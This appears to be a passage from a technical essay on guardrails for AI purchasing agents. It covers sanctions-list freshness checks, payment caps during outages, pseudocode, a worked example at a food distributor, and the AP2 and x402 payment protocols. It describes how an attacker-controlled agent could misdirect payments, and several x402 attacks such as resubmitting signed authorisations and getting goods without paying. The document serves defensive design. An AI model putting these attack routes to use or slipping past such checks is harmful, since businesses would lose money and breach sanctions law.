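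The design of the cap also matters. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that an attacker has taken over while its approvals are still valid. Their example, put into dollars, has four invoices, one for $12,000 and three for $4,000 each. Each supplier has an original bank account and an approved alternative, and the manager allows at most one supplier to switch. The supplier owed $12,000 has switched, but the payment software can't confirm this before the invoices are due.

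A cap on the total paid to alternative accounts has to be at least $12,000, or the agent couldn't pay the largest supplier. The attacker can then misdirect all $24,000 by paying that supplier's old account and the alternative accounts of the other three. If the software instead allows only one payment of any size to an alternative account, the attacker can misdirect at most $16,000.

In tests with simulated amounts, using batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter could change, limiting the number of payments reduced the maximum amount an attacker could misdirect by 16 to 17 percent. In a set of existing payment scenarios, where only one payment could change, the reduction was 2.7 percent. Waiting helps much more, because in the model no money goes astray if every payment can wait for a trusted check and still meet its deadline. The agent should therefore release only the payments that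 can't wait, and limit the number of those.

A second source can settle some checks during an outage if it gets its data independently of the first. If only one source shows a match, the payment should stop until someone finds out why the two disagree.

A person can also review the payment, but the guardrail needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers by then. For sanctions, that rule should be to block the payment, and the agent can then ask the supplier for more time or look for another supplier. The reviewer also needs information the agent lacks, so a manager should look up the supplier before approving the payment.

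All these holds do less harm when the agent runs its checks early. If it starts each check two days before the invoice is due, a two-hour outage won't make the payment late.

### A rule and its pseudocode

These cases suggest a simple rule. The agent proceeds if a recent enough copy of the list clearly shows no match, and refuses once staff have confirmed a match. Any other result counts as unknown. The guardrail then holds the action if a wrong decision could break the law or do irreversible harm. Otherwise, the agent may proceed up to a fixed cap, and the guardrail checks again later.

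The pseudocode below applies this rule to sanctions checks. Actions with no freshness limit skip the check.

```
LIMIT = { place_order: 24 hours, pay_supplier: 1 hour }

check(supplier, action):
    try, for at most 3 seconds:
        list = newest copy that passed its tests
        age  = now - list.collected_at
        log(supplier, action, list.version, age)
        if supplier or a known owner is on list: return MATCH
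        if age > LIMIT[action]:                 return UNKNOWN
        return CLEAR
    on a timeout or any error:
        return UNKNOWN

approve(invoice):
    result = check(invoice.company, pay_supplier)
    if result is CLEAR and the manager agrees:
        return a signed approval with its own id, an end time, and
            the invoice number, company, bank account and amount
    otherwise: hold the invoice

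pay(payment, approval):
    if the approval has expired, or someone withdrew or used it:
        refuse
    if invoice number, company, account or amount differ:
        refuse
    result = check(payment.company, pay_supplier)   # last check
    if result is MATCH:    hold for the sanctions staff
    if result is UNKNOWN:  hold until the deadline, then refuse
    if result is CLEAR:
        bank.send(payment, approval.id)             # commitment
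        if the bank's reply times out:
            ask the bank about approval.id before any retry
```

The program measures the list's age from when the vendor collected the data, not from when the list was downloaded. It checks for a match before it checks the age, because a match in an old copy is still a reason to stop. It contacts the bank only after a "clear" result, so a failed lookup or a crash during the last check can't release the money.

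The program repeats the check just before commitment, the step that the distributor can't take back. Zheng and colleagues give examples of how that step differs between payment methods. With one American provider of bank transfers, a customer can cancel until the provider submits the payment to the banking network. If a customer cancels a mailed cheque on the platform that issued it, the recipient can still deposit it unless the bank also stops it. New York State auditors found that a public university had paid $544 twice because somebody cashed the original cheque before the stop took effect.

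A tiny gap remains between the last check and the bank's action, because no single step can both check the treasury's list and act on the bank's money.

### The purchasing agent on three days

Suppose the food distributor has improved its setup since the first example. Its vendor now collects the treasury's list every 15 minutes, and the guardrail immediately downloads each new file. The agent makes about five payments an hour.

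On a normal Tuesday, the agent asks at 16:05 to pay Harbour Foods $9,200 for peanut butter. The guardrail finds no match in version 812 of the list, which is five minutes old. The manager agrees at 16:40, and the guardrail signs an approval for that invoice, company, bank account and amount. It then checks the newest copy of the list, from 16:30, and again finds no match, so the payment goes to the bank. The log contains the version and age of the list for both checks.

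On Wednesday, the vendor's service is down from 14:00 to 16:00. The last good copy is from 13:45, so it reaches the one-hour limit at 14:45.

| Time | Event | What the guardrail does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The download fails | It alerts staff and keeps using the copy from 13:45 |
| 14:30 | The agent asks to pay a $2,600 invoice that the manager has approved | It lets the payment through, because the copy is 45 minutes old |
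| 14:50 | The agent asks to pay $3,100, due on Friday | It holds the payment, because the copy is 65 minutes old |
| 15:00 | The agent cancels a duplicate order | It lets the agent proceed |
| 15:10 | The agent asks to pay $1,400 for a truck that leaves at 16:00 | It holds the payment and asks a manager to search the treasury's website by 15:40 |
| 15:25 | The manager finds no match | It releases this payment and records who searched and when |
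| 16:00 | The service returns with a new list | It releases the $3,100 after a new check and rescreens the payments it made during the outage |

The two-hour outage stopped automatic payments for only 75 minutes and affected about six of them. Only the truck payment couldn't wait. If nobody had searched the website by 15:40, the guardrail would have refused that payment and the agent would have looked for another truck.

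On Thursday, the guardrail clears another Harbour Foods invoice at 09:30. The manager approves it and schedules the payment for 16:00. At 10:00 the treasury adds Harbour Foods to its sanctions list. The approval is genuine and its details still match the payment, but the guardrail rescreens waiting payments whenever a new list arrives, and it holds this one at 10:15. The sanctions staff confirm the match with the list, and the distributor doesn't send the money. If the rescreening had failed, the last check at 16:00 would have found the match.

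The guardrail can't catch every such case. If the designation had come at 15:50, the 15:45 copy of the list would not have included it, and the payment would have gone out at 16:00. The guardrail would have received the designation at 16:00 at the earliest, possibly just after it sent the payment.

Staff might still be able to act after that. In the Okko case, OFSI concluded that Deutsche Bank's customer had a "narrow window" in which it could have asked the bank to cancel the first payment. But once a US bank has the order, cancelling it would require OFAC's authorisation. The guardrail should therefore alert the sanctions staff and the bank at once, and let them decide whether to cancel.

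### Where AP2 puts its checks

Companies are building payment systems for agents, which affect where a last check can go. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards. AP2 replaces a click on "buy" with a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a mandate for one particular purchase to contain the payee, the amount, the payment method and a code calculated from the checkout details. This ties the approval to a fixed payment, as the pseudocode does. If the user will be away, they sign an "open" mandate with limits, such as a list of permitted payees or a price range. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a purchase within those limits.

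AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among several parties. The company that provides the user's payment credential verifies the payment mandate before releasing the credential, and the card network may also verify the mandate. The merchant verifies what the agent is buying, and the merchant's payment processor verifies that the credential covers that purchase. Each party must run its checks in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model for other work.

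These rules compare signed records with each other and with the purchase, but none requires checking a sanctions list or a recall register. Banks still have to obey sanctions law, and any party can challenge a payment before the bank authorises it, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. But the distributor can't assume that a valid mandate means somebody has screened the supplier.

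The distributor could put its own guardrail in front of the agent's signing key. The agent would prepare the closed mandate, and the guardrail would sign it only after checking the list. The gap would then run from the signature to the bank's authorisation. A bank that screens the payee itself could shorten the gap further.

AP2 also lets developers define new kinds of limit, so the distributor could require signed proof of a sanctions check less than an hour old. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so this requirement would fail closed. The software can then report an "unresolved constraint", and the user can return and approve the purchase directly. Direct approval works well if the agent wasn't sure which shoes the user wanted, but it doesn't help with sanctions, because the user's consent doesn't affect whether the payee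 is on the list. The guardrail would have to repeat the lookup before anyone completed the purchase.

A signature doesn't show that a record is the latest one. Zheng and colleagues point out that an issuer may sign one version and then another, and both signatures remain valid. If the payment software accepts payments without proof, a compromised agent can leave the proof out, much as a thief can leave out a website's stapled certificate status.

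AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its example mandate lasts an hour. A short lifetime limits the age of the user's approval but not the age of the sanctions list.

### x402 and payments that can't be reversed

x402, a payment protocol Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a single web request in digital currency. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) describe the steps in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*. The server answers the first request with a price, and the agent signs an authorisation and sends the request again. The server usually asks another service, called a facilitator, to verify the authorisation and then settle the payment by submitting it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The server then delivers what the agent bought.

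Coinbase runs a facilitator that screens payments against OFAC's sanctions data just before it submits them. This check doesn't fully protect the payer because, as Cloudflare explains, using a facilitator is optional, and the facilitator only passes on a transaction that the agent has already signed.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the usual scheme for the digital dollar USDC on Ethereum-type networks, anyone who has the signed authorisation can submit it. A sanctioned supplier could therefore submit an authorisation that Coinbase had rejected, either through another facilitator or directly. The distributor is committed once its agent signs, so its guardrail has to check the list before then.

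The payment authorisation includes the payer, the payee, the amount, a validity period and a one-time number, as Fireblocks shows. If the guardrail makes it valid for only one minute, a supplier can't save it for later. But the signature doesn't cover the goods, and Ling and colleagues found that a buyer could sign a payment for one item and use it to get another at the same price. Likewise, a distributor that paid for a safe lot of peanut butter couldn't prove from the payment alone which lot it had bought.

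Sellers also have a check-to-use gap if they deliver after the facilitator has verified a payment but before it settles. Ling and colleagues trace this kind of flaw back to Bishop and Dilger's work on Unix files. In tests by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18 percent of such deliveries went unpaid even with an honest facilitator. Sellers can prevent this by waiting for final settlement, but the buyer then waits longer.

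Final settlement also removes some of the choices that card payments allow. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that none of x402's three schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. A payment under the basic scheme can't be reversed, and a refund is a separate payment that the seller has to make. The distributor can still cap its losses during an outage, but later reconciliation may only show how much it has lost. If the seller has come under sanctions in the meantime, accepting a refund could be a further breach.

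In another scheme, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers together. If the seller is designated after the agent signs the vouchers, it might therefore still collect the money. Cloudflare has proposed a scheme that postpones settlement. This would leave time for another check, but the check would help only if the payer could still stop the payment.

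Four Pillars' *Centralized Responsibility Is All x402 Needs* raises the question of whether an open protocol needs a central body to enforce verification standards and bear the losses from security failures. Such a body could require a sanctions check, but a payer would still want its own check before signing.

Most x402 payments are too small to justify human review. Coinbase reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million in total, or about 28 cents each. If an agent is buying a weather forecast for that price and can't check the seller, it should refuse and try another seller, because having a manager review the payment would cost far more than the forecast. A $9,200 invoice is large enough to justify a few minutes of a manager's time.
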